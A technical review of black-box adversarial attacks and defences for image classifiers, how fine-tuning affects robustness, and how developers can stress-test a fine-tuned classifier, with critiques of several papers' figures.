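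CISA performed best among the label-only attacks, and MCG, which Song and colleagues used as a baseline for their edited images, performed best among the score-based ones. MCG and three other score-based attacks that use substitute models, including BASES, needed fewer queries and smaller changes than the rest.

This ranking doesn't carry over to hardened classifiers. In the table above, BASES found at most a fifth as many errors as Square Attack, even with ten substitute models. A tester who picks the top method from a leaderboard should check what kind of classifiers produced the ranking. The collection also covers only attacks from 2017 to 2023, so it leaves out newer label-only methods such as ADBA.

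Zheng and colleagues also found that images far from the decision boundary took more queries to attack, whatever the method. They found ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 harder to attack through queries than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and attribute this to smoother decision boundaries. A fixed query budget is therefore a weaker test of some architectures than of others.

A single attack can exaggerate the difference in robustness between two classifiers. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, the bandit method, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, succeeded on 87.1% of images for an undefended ResNet-50 and 76.5% for an undefended ViT-B/16. Square Attack succeeded on 99.5% and 97.9%, so nearly all of the transformer's apparent advantage came from the bandit method running out of queries.

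### Defences that disturb the search

Some defences make errors harder to find without removing them. *Random Logit Scaling* describes the extreme case, a defence that multiplies the logits by a new random number for each query. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the bandit method found errors for 100% of 1,000 images without the defence and 1.56% with it. But the defence never changes the predicted label, so every adversarial example for the undefended classifier still fools the defended one, and errors still existed for all 1,000 images.

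This is useful to an operator who wants to make attacks harder to carry out, but the 1.56% is a bad measure of how often the classifier is wrong on altered images.

#### Noise on inputs, features or outputs

The oldest approach adds random noise to the submitted image, the network's internal features, or the logits. Two queries for the same image then return different scores, and the noise can hide the small differences that a search relies on. Noise can also change the predicted label, so it lowers accuracy somewhat.

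A tester can reduce random noise in the classifier's scores by submitting each candidate image k times and averaging the results. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. Averaging divides the standard deviation of independent noise by √k, so 25 repeats cut it to a fifth. With 25 repeats per image, however, a budget of 10,000 queries covers only 400 candidates.

The table gives results from *Random Logit Scaling* for Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The first success column is for the plain attack with up to 10,000 queries.

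| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | Plain attack | 25 repeats | 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | – | – |
| Weak input noise | 0.78 | 89.8% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Stronger input noise | 3.44 | 79.0% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Noise on features | 0.64 | 70.9% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| Noise on logits | 0.44 | 66.2% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 43.1% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

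Averaging over 25 queries removed most of the noise's effect. With 100 repeats, the attack's success rates against the noise defences fell again, presumably because the search had too few steps left. The number of steps is unclear because the paper equates 10,000 queries at 100 repeats with 500 steps, but that many queries allows only 100.

#### Random scaling of the logits

Random scaling does more damage than noise because of how a search keeps its records. The defence draws a multiplier m uniformly between 0.5 and an upper limit, and returns probabilities computed from m times the logits. For any two classes with true probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, the returned ratio is

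pᵢ′/pⱼ′ = (pᵢ/pⱼ)ᵐ.

A ratio above 1 stays above 1 for any positive m, so changing m affects the size of the margin but not the order of the classes.

Suppose the search calculates margins from log probabilities, and its best image so far has a true margin of 2. If the defence drew m = 0.6 for that query, the search recorded a margin of 1.2. A new candidate with a true margin of 1 is much better, but the search accepts it only if the new draw of m is below 1.2. That happens about 7% of the time if the upper limit on m is 10, and about 0.07% of the time if the limit is 1,000. One low draw can therefore block nearly all further progress. The search still accepts a misclassified image, because its margin is negative and stays negative whatever the multiplier.

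This also explains an odd result on ImageNet. With an upper limit of 1,000 queries, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate on a ResNet-50 from 100% to 48.5%, but the mean number of queries in successful searches also fell, from 74 to 14. The mean fell because the searches that still succeeded were mostly those that found an error almost immediately, before a lucky draw could block them.

*Random Logit Scaling* presents another result as a sign of genuine robustness. When the upper limit was 10, raising the query limit from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the success rate only from 51.3% to 56.4%. That doesn't establish robustness, because a blocked search also produces a plateau, and averaging over 100 queries raised the rate to 74.1% on the same classifier. The paper warns that the defence has little effect on label-only attacks, and that an attacker with enough repeated queries can cancel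 the randomness.

The headline figures also seem to favour the defence. In a separate comparison of multiplier ranges, the same attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images succeeded on 69.3% and 53.0%, against 59.9% and 43.1% on the sample of 1,000. Sampling error with 1,000 images is about plus or minus three percentage points, so something else in the set-up probably differed.

The scores also become less reliable for honest users. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its actual accuracy, rose from 2.7 points to 4.0 with the narrower range and 4.5 with the wider one.

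#### Scores that point the wrong way

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a 2022 defence, uses no randomness. It adjusts the logits before returning them so that the attacker's loss follows a chosen curve. In the version that later papers test, the curve rises and falls like a sine wave as the true margin shrinks, so a search that accepts only improvements gets stuck in the first dip.

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, AAA cut Square Attack's success rate to 45.8%. *Random Logit Scaling* then tested an adapted version of the attack that reverses its goal after a fixed number of failed steps, so that it climbs out of one dip and descends into the next. When it reversed after ten failures, its success rate rose to 81.4%, and successful searches took a mean of 2,946 queries, up from 115. The plain test had missed errors on more than a third of the images that a modest change to the search could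 find.

#### Gradient confusion

The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* is designed to control the gradient direction that an attacker can infer from the model's scores. For each query, it computes the model's true gradient, then searches for a set of probabilities whose gradient would point away from the true one, while keeping the predicted label and limiting how far the probabilities move.

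The paper derives how often this misleads a random search. Let θ be the angle between the true gradient and the one that the returned scores imply. For a very small step in a random direction, only the part of the step that lies in the plane of the two gradients matters, and that part is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane. The two gradients disagree about whether the step helps in two wedges, each θ degrees wide. The search therefore makes the wrong decision with probability

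2θ/360 = θ/180.

At an angle of 50 degrees, 28% of the decisions are wrong. At 90 degrees, half are wrong and the scores give no information about the direction. For larger steps, the guarantee includes a subtracted term that grows with the step size and the number of colour values, so it is weak for Square Attack, which makes large changes.

Ten ImageNet photographs had average angles between 24.5 and 84.4 degrees, many of them near 50. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average stayed around 25 to 28 degrees, which corresponds to about 15% wrong decisions under the formula. If the formula is roughly right for real attacks, most decisions remain correct, and the defence should mostly slow a search rather than stop it. But the main tests limited every attack to 1,000 queries. Within that limit, Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and from 97.9% to 33.8%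 on ViT-B/16.

The test against adapted attackers is weak. It used two methods on ViT-B/16, both built into Square Attack.

| Defence | Averaging over 10 queries | Reversing after 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

Both adapted attacks did worse against gradient confusion than the plain attack. An adapted attack should at least match the one it replaces, so neither suited this defence. Averaging can't help against a defence without randomness, because ten identical queries return the same answer, and the reversing attack targets AAA's sine curve. The paper scores each defence by the better of the two adapted results, which gives gradient confusion 30.1%, although the plain attack reached 33.8%. Nobody has yet shown how well an attack designed for gradient confusion would work.

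The two 2026 defences also come from the same department and share an author, so independent tests would be valuable. The returned scores are further from the real ones than with the other defences. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, against 0.33 for random scaling and 0.28 for AAA. The 0.58 average is above the defence's limit of 0.5, perhaps because the defence rescales the probabilities after the optimisation.

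#### Unseen preprocessing

Many services crop, resize or compress images for practical reasons before classifying them, and this interferes with a search that doesn't account for it. If a service shrinks images by averaging neighbouring pixels, a change that brightens one pixel and darkens the next by the same amount disappears before it reaches the classifier. Changes to parts of the image that are cropped out have no effect.

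Djilani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, which found that unknown preprocessing made attacks about seven times less effective. Attacks designed for the preprocessing easily overcame it. Developers who test their own classifier know the preprocessing, so they have no reason to accept this loss of effectiveness. An outside auditor can ask what preprocessing the classifier uses.

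#### Detectors for series of similar queries

A query search submits hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. A stateful detector stores a compact fingerprint of each recent query and compares new queries with it. If too many are similar, it blocks the account or alerts the operator. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* is one paper on this kind of detector. These detectors must also avoid flagging harmless series of similar images, such as frames from a video or several shots of the same scene.

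A detector doesn't change the classifier's labels, so if it stops a search after 200 queries, the tester learns something about the detector but almost nothing about whether the image has an adversarial version nearby. Detection rates also depend on the attack. Catching every standard search is an easy test for a detector because those searches aren't designed to avoid it. Plain Square Attack similarly made AAA look far stronger than it was. To assess both the classifier and the detector, an operator can run the search with the detector switched off, then test the detector separately against an attacker who knows how it works.

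### Tests that report too many failures

A high success rate may reflect a large perturbation budget more than a weak classifier. On the hardened ResNet-50, TREMBA succeeded on 3.56% of images at a budget of 4/255, 9.52% at 8/255 and 32.67% at 16/255. The rates at the two larger budgets don't measure how often the attack succeeds at 4/255.

It is easy to lose track of which budget a success rate belongs to. Djilani and colleagues give a rate of about 79% for Square Attack in two places. One is a summary, which says that the rate drops from 79.04% to 16.06% against an adversarially trained model. The second number matches the hardened ResNet-50 at 4/255, which suggests that the first belongs to the ordinary ResNet-50 at the same budget. But the main text, where it says that the gap between the two models narrows, gives the 79% for a budget of 16/255 with twice as many queries. The paper's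 tables don't list the figure, so it is unsafe to quote it with either budget.

Results on undefended classifiers can also exaggerate what an attack would do elsewhere. LGV, a transfer attack that collects many versions of its substitute model during extra training, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 87.39% of images. It fooled a ResNet-18 trained with a 2020 form of adversarial training on only 2.17%. Djilani and colleagues argue that much of the literature overstates the threat for this reason. However, a fine-tuned classifier without adversarial training may be much closer in vulnerability to the ordinary ResNet-50.

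#### Errors that happen by chance

A classifier that adds noise to its inputs can get an image wrong on one query and right on the next. A search that stops at the first wrong label will then count accidents as successes. Suppose an image has a 0.1% chance of the wrong label on any query. Over 1,000 queries, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

even if the search has made no progress. The tester can guard against this by submitting the final image many more times and recording how often the label is wrong. A fair comparison also submits the unaltered image the same number of times, because the noise may cause errors there too.

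#### Images that change on the way to the classifier

Many experiments feed altered pixel values directly into a local copy of the network, whereas a deployed service receives an image file. Rounding and compression can erase very small changes, so an image that the local copy misclassifies may be classified correctly by the service. The attack would then look more effective in the experiment than it is against the service.

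For a fair test, the tester should submit the saved file through the real interface and count it as a success only if the label is still wrong. The tester should also measure the perturbation on the saved file, since rounding and compression can push it over the budget.

#### Comparisons under unequal access

A new attack can also look better than it is because the attacks it is compared with had fewer resources. Suya and colleagues found this in published comparisons when they sorted attacks by their assumptions about the tester. One paper had reported beating a query-based baseline, but its claim no longer held after Suya and colleagues improved the baseline by letting it use substitute models.

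The *BlackboxBench* leaderboard should be read with similar care. MCG leads the score-based attacks, but it learns from substitute models, while Square Attack uses only the classifier's outputs. The ranking is useful to a tester who has good substitutes, but for a tester who has none, the relevant comparison is the best attack that doesn't use them.

Poorly chosen settings have the same effect as missing access. The implausibly low figure for HopSkipJump in the ADBA comparison, for example, makes every other method in that table look stronger. Researchers proposing a defence face the opposite temptation, because their defence looks better if the attacks or the rival defences are badly tuned. *Random Logit Scaling* handled one such case well. The paper that introduced noise on features hadn't published its noise levels, so *Random Logit Scaling* searched for a level that worked well on each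 classifier before comparing the two defences.

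## What fine-tuning does to robustness

A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model has to test the result even if someone has already tested the parent, because the new task has its own classes and therefore its own decision boundaries. Suppose a frozen layer computes two features, with values 3 and 0.2 for one photograph of a bird, and the perturbation budget allows each feature to change by at most 0.3. The parent separates birds from cars by the sign of the first feature, so its margin stays at or above 2.7 under any permitted change. A new final layer that separates two bird species by the sign of the second feature has a margin of only 0.2. A permitted change can bring that margin to −0.1 and cause an error, even though both models compute the same features.

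Training on the new task can also change the features, and the classifier may start to rely on fragile new ones that a small perturbation can reverse.

### Robustness rises and then falls

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, repeated an attack throughout training to see when robustness changes. Their parent was ViT-Base, a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images in 21,843 classes. They fine-tuned 231 models on six datasets, using seven methods:

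- full fine-tuning
- linear probing
- LoRA
- BitFit, which trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds
- Adapter, which inserts small trainable layers
- Compacter, which builds such layers from products of smaller matrices
- (IA)³, which learns factors that scale the model's internal activations.

On five of the datasets they measured accuracy under white-box PGD, with an L-infinity budget of 1/255 and 15 steps of 0.25/255. They ran the attack every 50 training steps up to step 700 and less often after that, which gave about 2,100 measurements.

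The clearest result comes from Caltech-256, a set of about 30,600 photographs in 256 classes. With BitFit, LoRA, Adapter and full fine-tuning, ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. A developer who tracked only ordinary accuracy would have missed this drop.

Robust accuracy rises early partly because it can't exceed ordinary accuracy, which starts near zero while the new final layer is still random. The later fall is more informative. Li and colleagues attribute it to fragile features that the model learns from the new data, but they infer this from the curves without measuring the features. Gradient masking probably isn't the cause, because it would have made the classifier look more robust.

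Fine-tuning reduced robustness less on easier tasks. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all appear in the parent model's training data, robustness stayed fairly stable during the last two points of accuracy improvement. On Caltech-256, Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) and CUB-200 (200 bird species), robustness dropped sharply during the last ten points.

#### Which methods did best

To compare the methods, Li and colleagues plotted the accuracy and robust accuracy of every saved version of a model. They kept the versions that no other version beat on both measures, and calculated the area under the curve through them. If one version has an accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 25%, and the final version has 90% and 10%, the area is about 0.2, compared with 0.09 for the final version alone. The score therefore depends heavily on the best versions saved during training, but developers usually release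 the final one.

| Method | Share of weights trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
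| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit came first on the two CIFAR datasets and Compacter on the other three. Full fine-tuning and linear probing were below average on all five. Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and Compacter suits complex ones. The claim about BitFit is better supported than the one about Compacter, because Compacter led BitFit by only 0.01 on each of the three harder datasets, and the table gives no margin of error.

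The paper's text also swaps some percentages between datasets. It reports Compacter as 57.5% above the average on Caltech-256 and 24% above on Stanford Dogs, but the values in the table give the reverse. It also swaps BitFit's figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

#### A simple linear model

Li and colleagues motivate the experiments with a small mathematical model, adapted from earlier work on training from scratch. It makes these assumptions:

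- There are two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1.
- Each input has one feature that strongly predicts the label and d features that weakly predict it. Each weak feature is independent and normally distributed, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.
- The pretrained weights are 0 for the strong feature and 1/d for each weak one.
- Fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of the weights, and the classifier outputs the sign of the weighted sum.

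With d = 100 and η = 0.233, a single weak feature has the right sign 59% of the time. The average of all 100 has a mean of 0.233 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so before fine-tuning the classifier is right 99% of the time. Moving every feature by 0.233 against the label brings this mean to zero and the accuracy to 50%. Moving them by 0.466 reduces the accuracy to 1%. The smaller η is, the smaller the change needed to defeat the classifier.

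The paper derives that 99% accuracy requires

η ≥ 2.33/√(k + d).

For d = 100, the requirement falls from 0.233 with no fine-tuning to 0.165 when k = d. Li and colleagues infer that full fine-tuning lets a classifier reach high accuracy with weaker, more fragile features, and that simpler tasks, which they represent by a smaller d, require stronger features.

The derivation appears to contain an error. When k = d, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which can't change the sign of the sum, so both accuracy and robustness stay exactly as they were. The formula treats the added weight as if it fell on new, independent features, but doubling the weight of an existing feature quadruples that feature's contribution to the variance. The variance is therefore (d + 3k)/d², not (d + k)/d², and the requirement becomes

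η ≥ 2.33·√(d + 3k)/(d + k).

This is 0.233 at both k = 0 and k = 100, and slightly higher in between. The published formula would hold if fine-tuning brought in k features that the parent had ignored, which is closer to what Li and colleagues have in mind. But that would build the new fragile features into the model as an assumption instead of explaining them. The measurements don't follow the number of trained weights either, since linear probing trains the fewest and full fine-tuning the most, and both did poorly.

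#### What a black-box test could add

Li and colleagues leave black-box attacks to future work. A black-box test of the same models could support the fall in robustness but could not confirm the figures of 25% and 10%. If Square Attack left 60% of the images correctly classified at step 400 and 45% at the end, for example, accuracy would fall, as it did under PGD, but Square Attack would have missed many of the errors that PGD found. Equal results at both points would not refute the decline, because Square Attack might have missed more errors on the later model. A Square Attack result below 10% at the end would show that PGD had missed errors.

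The budget of 1/255 is also only one colour step. So on a service that accepts only ordinary image files, Square Attack would still work, but rounding would erase most of HopSkipJump's probes. A black-box test would be even less able to distinguish methods whose scores differ by 0.01.

#### Natural changes follow a different pattern

On the sixth dataset, DomainNet, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one kind of image, such as paintings or sketches, and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar kinds rose and then levelled off, rather than falling as it did under PGD. The methods also ranked differently. At their best points, full fine-tuning averaged 73% and linear probing 61%, and the other methods were close together. A classifier may therefore become much more vulnerable to small perturbations during training even if its accuracy on sketches and paintings doesn't drop.

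### Adversarial training on the new task

Developers can try to prevent the loss with robust fine-tuning, which is adversarial training on the new task. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current classifier within the perturbation budget, then updates the weights so that the classifier labels the altered images correctly. In symbols, it looks for the weights w that minimise the average over the training images of

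max L(f_w(x + d), y), over all changes d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss. The parent may itself be robust, meaning that its makers already used adversarial training, but nearly all popular public models are ordinary ones.

In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (September 2025), Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues showed that robust fine-tuning often fails when it starts from an ordinary pretrained model. They fine-tuned six such models on five datasets for 50 epochs. With Swin and a fixed training budget of 4/255, ordinary accuracy on FGVC-Aircraft, a set of 100 aircraft variants, was only 7.7%, and robust accuracy was 4.8%. Even a training budget of 1/255 could lower ordinary accuracy by up to 14 points.

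The failures coincided with delayed learning. Ordinary fine-tuning improves accuracy from the first epoch. With adversarial training at 4/255, accuracy began to rise only around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on a dataset of car models, and after epoch 30 on the aircraft dataset. Longer delays correlated with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the altered images distort useful pretrained features before the classifier has adapted to the task.

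#### Epsilon scheduling

Their remedy, epsilon scheduling, lets the classifier learn the task first. If t is the epoch and ε the final budget, the training budget is

- 0 for t < 12
- ε(t − 12)/25 for 12 ≤ t < 37
- ε from epoch 37 onwards.

With a final budget of 4/255, for example, the attack at epoch 22 can change each colour value by up to 1.6/255. When Ngnawé and colleagues raised the budget from zero to 4/255 in one step at epoch 12, instead of gradually, Swin's accuracy on the car models fell to 1.9% and did not recover.

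Scheduling raised ordinary accuracy in all 30 combinations of parent and dataset. It raised robust accuracy in 21 of them at 4/255 and, according to the paper's table, in 27 at 8/255. Each cell in the table below shows ordinary accuracy followed by robust accuracy at 4/255 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

| Parent | Training budget | Aircraft | Car models | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
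| Ordinary | Fixed | 7.6% / 4.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% | 83.3% / 61.5% |
| Ordinary | Scheduled | 78.4% / 38.0% | 88.9% / 57.7% | 89.4% / 61.5% |
| Robust | Fixed | 78.3% / 62.0% | 86.1% / 68.4% | 85.2% / 67.1% |
| Robust | Scheduled | 80.2% / 49.7% | 88.4% / 63.9% | 87.9% / 66.9% |

On the aircraft dataset, scheduling greatly improved the ordinary parent model, but the robust parent still had much higher robust accuracy (62.0% compared with 38.0%) at almost the same ordinary accuracy. On the robust parent, scheduling slightly raised ordinary accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by up to 12 points. The two parents were pretrained on different data, so robust pretraining may not explain the whole difference between them.

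*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) also favours fine-tuning from robust pretrained models. These models took the top three places in its ranking for five-epoch full fine-tuning, but an ordinary ViT-Base came sixth, ahead of a larger robust ConvNeXt in eighth.

A developer with a robust parent can also use robust linear initialisation, which trains only the final layer on adversarial examples before continuing adversarial training on the whole network. According to *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), this raised robustness on Stanford Dogs by an average of 23.64% at a budget of 4/255 and 11.70% at 8/255, compared with standard full fine-tuning. Training with the one-step FGSM attack instead of PGD lowered robustness by at most 1.22% and cut the training time to about a quarter. The method seems to depend on the parent being robust, since Ngnawé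 and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial linear probing failed badly on a non-robust one.

LoRA doesn't avoid these problems. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on four image datasets. After LoRA fine-tuning on unaltered images, accuracy under PGD was often below 30%, and simply adding PGD examples could make training unstable.

#### Measures that flatter a failed classifier

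A robustness test needs more than one number, because attack success rate alone can make a nearly useless classifier look more robust than a much more accurate one. On the aircraft, the failed Swin model's accuracy fell from 7.7% to 4.8% under attack, a success rate of 38%. The scheduled version's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 32.0%, a success rate of 57%.

Ngnawé and colleagues propose "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to ε. The failed model scores 6.1% on this measure and the scheduled one 53.8%. But better ordinary accuracy can raise the average even when robustness at the full budget falls. For Swin on Stanford Dogs at 8/255, scheduling raised expected robustness from 26.7% to 31.1% while robust accuracy fell from 11.1% to 8.7%.

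### Stronger attacks and black-box results

Most of the figures above come from gradient attacks alone. Ngnawé and colleagues mainly used ten steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack. They ran the full AutoAttack only on the Swin models for aircraft and cars. For the scheduled classifiers at 4/255, switching to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from 32.0% to 31.4% on aircraft and from 43.2% to 42.0% on cars. The drops at 8/255 were below one point, so the gradient attacks had already found nearly all the adversarial examples that AutoAttack could find.

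The check also exposed an inconsistency. With a fixed budget of 8/255, Swin's ordinary accuracy on the cars is 13.2% in the main results but 6.5% in the AutoAttack comparison, which suggests that the figures come from different training runs. Both versions failed, but the gap is a reason not to read much into a single run. The check was probably so limited because AutoAttack took from 4 hours to 24 or more on evaluations that APGD finished within five minutes.

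In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) used the full AutoAttack more widely. They started from ordinary parent models and used an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Their method, SAFT, spends one epoch finding the weights with the largest gradients during adversarial training, then trains only the top 5% of the weights it searches. The table gives ordinary accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for a ViT-Base. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

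| Training on the new task | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 96.3% / 0.0% | 86.1% / 0.0% | 80.9% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial, all weights | 85.0% / 41.2% | 64.1% / 22.6% | 58.8% / 14.9% |
| Adversarial, LoRA | 79.5% / 38.6% | 60.8% / 19.8% | 55.5% / 4.9% |
| Adversarial, SAFT | 82.6% / 41.6% | 62.6% / 21.8% | 54.4% / 14.3% |

The first row is the most useful for a black-box tester. PGD with 20 steps had also reduced robust accuracy to 0.0%, so every image had an adversarial version within the budget. If a black-box search on such a classifier gave a robust accuracy of 30%, the search would have missed an adversarial version of every image in that 30%.

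SAFT's advantage over LoRA was largest on TinyImageNet, where LoRA lost most of its robustness. Wang and colleagues argue that LoRA's low-rank corrections can't express the changes that robustness requires there. Their claim that SAFT can beat training all the weights has less support, because under AutoAttack SAFT was only 0.4 points better on CIFAR-10 and was worse on the other two datasets.

Published results for black-box searches on fine-tuned classifiers are hard to find. AutoAttack includes one such search, Square Attack, but neither Ngnawé and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report its results separately. The fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy was 41.2% under AutoAttack and 43.0% under PGD with 100 steps, so Square Attack probably added few errors that the gradient attacks had missed. A tester without gradients needs to know how many errors Square Attack would find alone,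 which these figures don't show.

Other recent studies leave the same gap:

- *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP at 1/255 and tested it with two gradient attacks and AutoAttack. Its headline robust accuracies, 35.61% for the basic method and 38.39% with extra regularisation, are averages over all three attacks and many datasets. Averaging in the weaker attacks raises these figures above the worst case.
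- Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 while limiting how far the features of unaltered images could move. Their main tests on CLIP used AutoAttack's first two gradient attacks, without Square Attack.
- *Elytra* (2025) used AutoAttack on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on images from Mapillary, a street-photo service. Its results table has a column headed "Square", but this stands next to one headed "Circle" and probably refers to the shape of a patch placed on the image.

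The *LORE* results also show that robust accuracy can be misleading on its own. On PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes, the version of CLIP trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on unaltered images and about 50% under attacks of 1/255 and 2/255. The original CLIP scored 62.3% on unaltered images. The fine-tuned model was probably giving nearly every image the same label, so attacks rarely changed its predictions, but those predictions were useless for telling the two classes apart.

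The mask tests on fine-tuned versions of ResNet-50 don't fill this gap, because they involved no adaptive search. Attacks through a public parent model don't fill it either, because they use the parent's gradients. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) stress the danger of such attacks in *Robustness Tokens*.

### A doubtful evaluation

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, aimed to help researchers choose a parent model to fine-tune. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (images of house numbers), then tested them with random noise, FGSM and PGD. The values of ε ranged from 0.001 to 0.5, but the paper doesn't state the norm, the number of PGD steps or how they scaled the noise. These are some of the lowest accuracies it reports.

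| Classifier | Unaltered images | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MNIST | 99.50% | 7.31% | 36.94% | 31.89% |
| MobileNet, MNIST | 99.49% | 90.13% | 10.22% | 69.62% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.05% | 4.79% | 4.79% | 5.59% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 93.88% | 26.82% | 26.82% | 28.28% |

In the first row, random noise did far more damage than two attacks that use the gradient. This is a warning sign of gradient masking or a faulty attack, unless the noise was much larger than the adversarial changes. The size of the noise can't explain the second row, where one FGSM step caused many more errors than PGD, which is another such sign. In the last two rows, the noise and FGSM figures are identical to two decimals, as are the highest accuracies for the same classifiers, which suggests a copying mistake.

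Readers can also check the MNIST results without rerunning anything. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity change of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is right for only about a tenth of the digits. True robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 therefore can't be much above 10%, yet FGSM and PGD never brought ResNet-50 below 31%. Either the attacks failed or ε was measured on another scale.

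The highest accuracies are just as strange. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.4% on unaltered images to at most 51.2% under noise, 48.2% under FGSM and 49.4% under PGD. These best results presumably come from the smallest ε, 0.001, which is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale. Random noise that faint should hardly affect a classifier. Since all three attacks reduced accuracy by about the same amount, the testing code may have changed the images in some other way, for example by rescaling or clipping them incorrectly.

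In John and Behmanush's tests on MNIST, MobileNet's accuracy under FGSM was 10.22%, no better than guessing among ten digits. They still conclude that MobileNet defends well against attacks on this dataset.

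## Running a stress test on a fine-tuned classifier

Developers testing a fine-tuned classifier should make the main decisions, including the perturbation budget, before the first query. If they choose the budget after seeing the results, they can produce almost any success rate.

Suppose a manufacturer fine-tunes a public vision transformer to sort photographs of circuit boards into "sound" and five kinds of defect.

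1. State the failure that matters. A defective board labelled "sound" reaches a customer, whereas a confusion between two defects costs little because a person repairs the board anyway. The search should therefore start from defective boards and count only the label "sound" as a success.
2. Fix the access level. It should match what an outsider would see, whether that is scores or only a label. A developer who also has the weights should add a white-box attack, because a black-box search usually misses many errors.
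3. Fix the norm and epsilon. L-infinity budgets of 4/255 for large photographs and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 make results comparable with published ones, but neither number has any special meaning for circuit boards. Testing two or three budgets shows how much the result depends on the choice.
4. Fix the query budget per image. It should include repeated queries and the final check of the saved file.

### Choosing the images

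The test images should be a random sample of photographs that were not in the training set and that resemble what the classifier will receive in use. Near-duplicates should be removed, because ten photographs of one board would count a single weakness ten times. Rare classes need their own sample, because 1,000 random photographs might include only eight with a hairline crack, which is too few to draw conclusions about cracks.

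If the attack succeeds on about a third of the images, the sampling error is roughly plus or minus 3 percentage points with 1,000 images and more than 5 with 300. It also helps to tune the attack's settings on about 50 additional images, so that the tester doesn't fit the attack to the images used to measure its success rate.

### Choosing a baseline

A success rate of 37% is hard to interpret without another classifier to compare it with. The parent model is seldom a fair comparison because its classes differ. An ImageNet model has no output for a cracked solder joint, so it has no margin to attack on the board photographs. Testing it on ImageNet photographs instead would change both the images and the task. CLIP is an exception because it can compare an image with any class name written as text.

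A linear probe on the frozen parent predicts the same classes as the fine-tuned classifier but keeps the parent's features. If the developer trains both on the same images, most of the difference between them comes from changing the features. The probe is therefore a like-for-like baseline, but an easy one to beat, because linear probing had one of the worst combinations of accuracy and robustness in the tests by Li and colleagues.

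The previous release is the better baseline for deciding whether to ship an update, because users already depend on it. If the product is itself a linear probe, the previous release may be the only useful baseline.

The tester has to run a new attack on each version of the classifier. Images that fooled the old version were tailored to its decision boundary, so reusing them would make the new version look more robust than it is.

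### Running the searches

The test should include a label-only search such as ADBA or HopSkipJump, an attack that uses the parent model's gradients and, if the service returns scores, a score-based search such as Square Attack. An image counts as a failure if any of these attacks finds an error, but the test report should also give each attack's success rate, because a large gap between the rates can reveal a faulty test.

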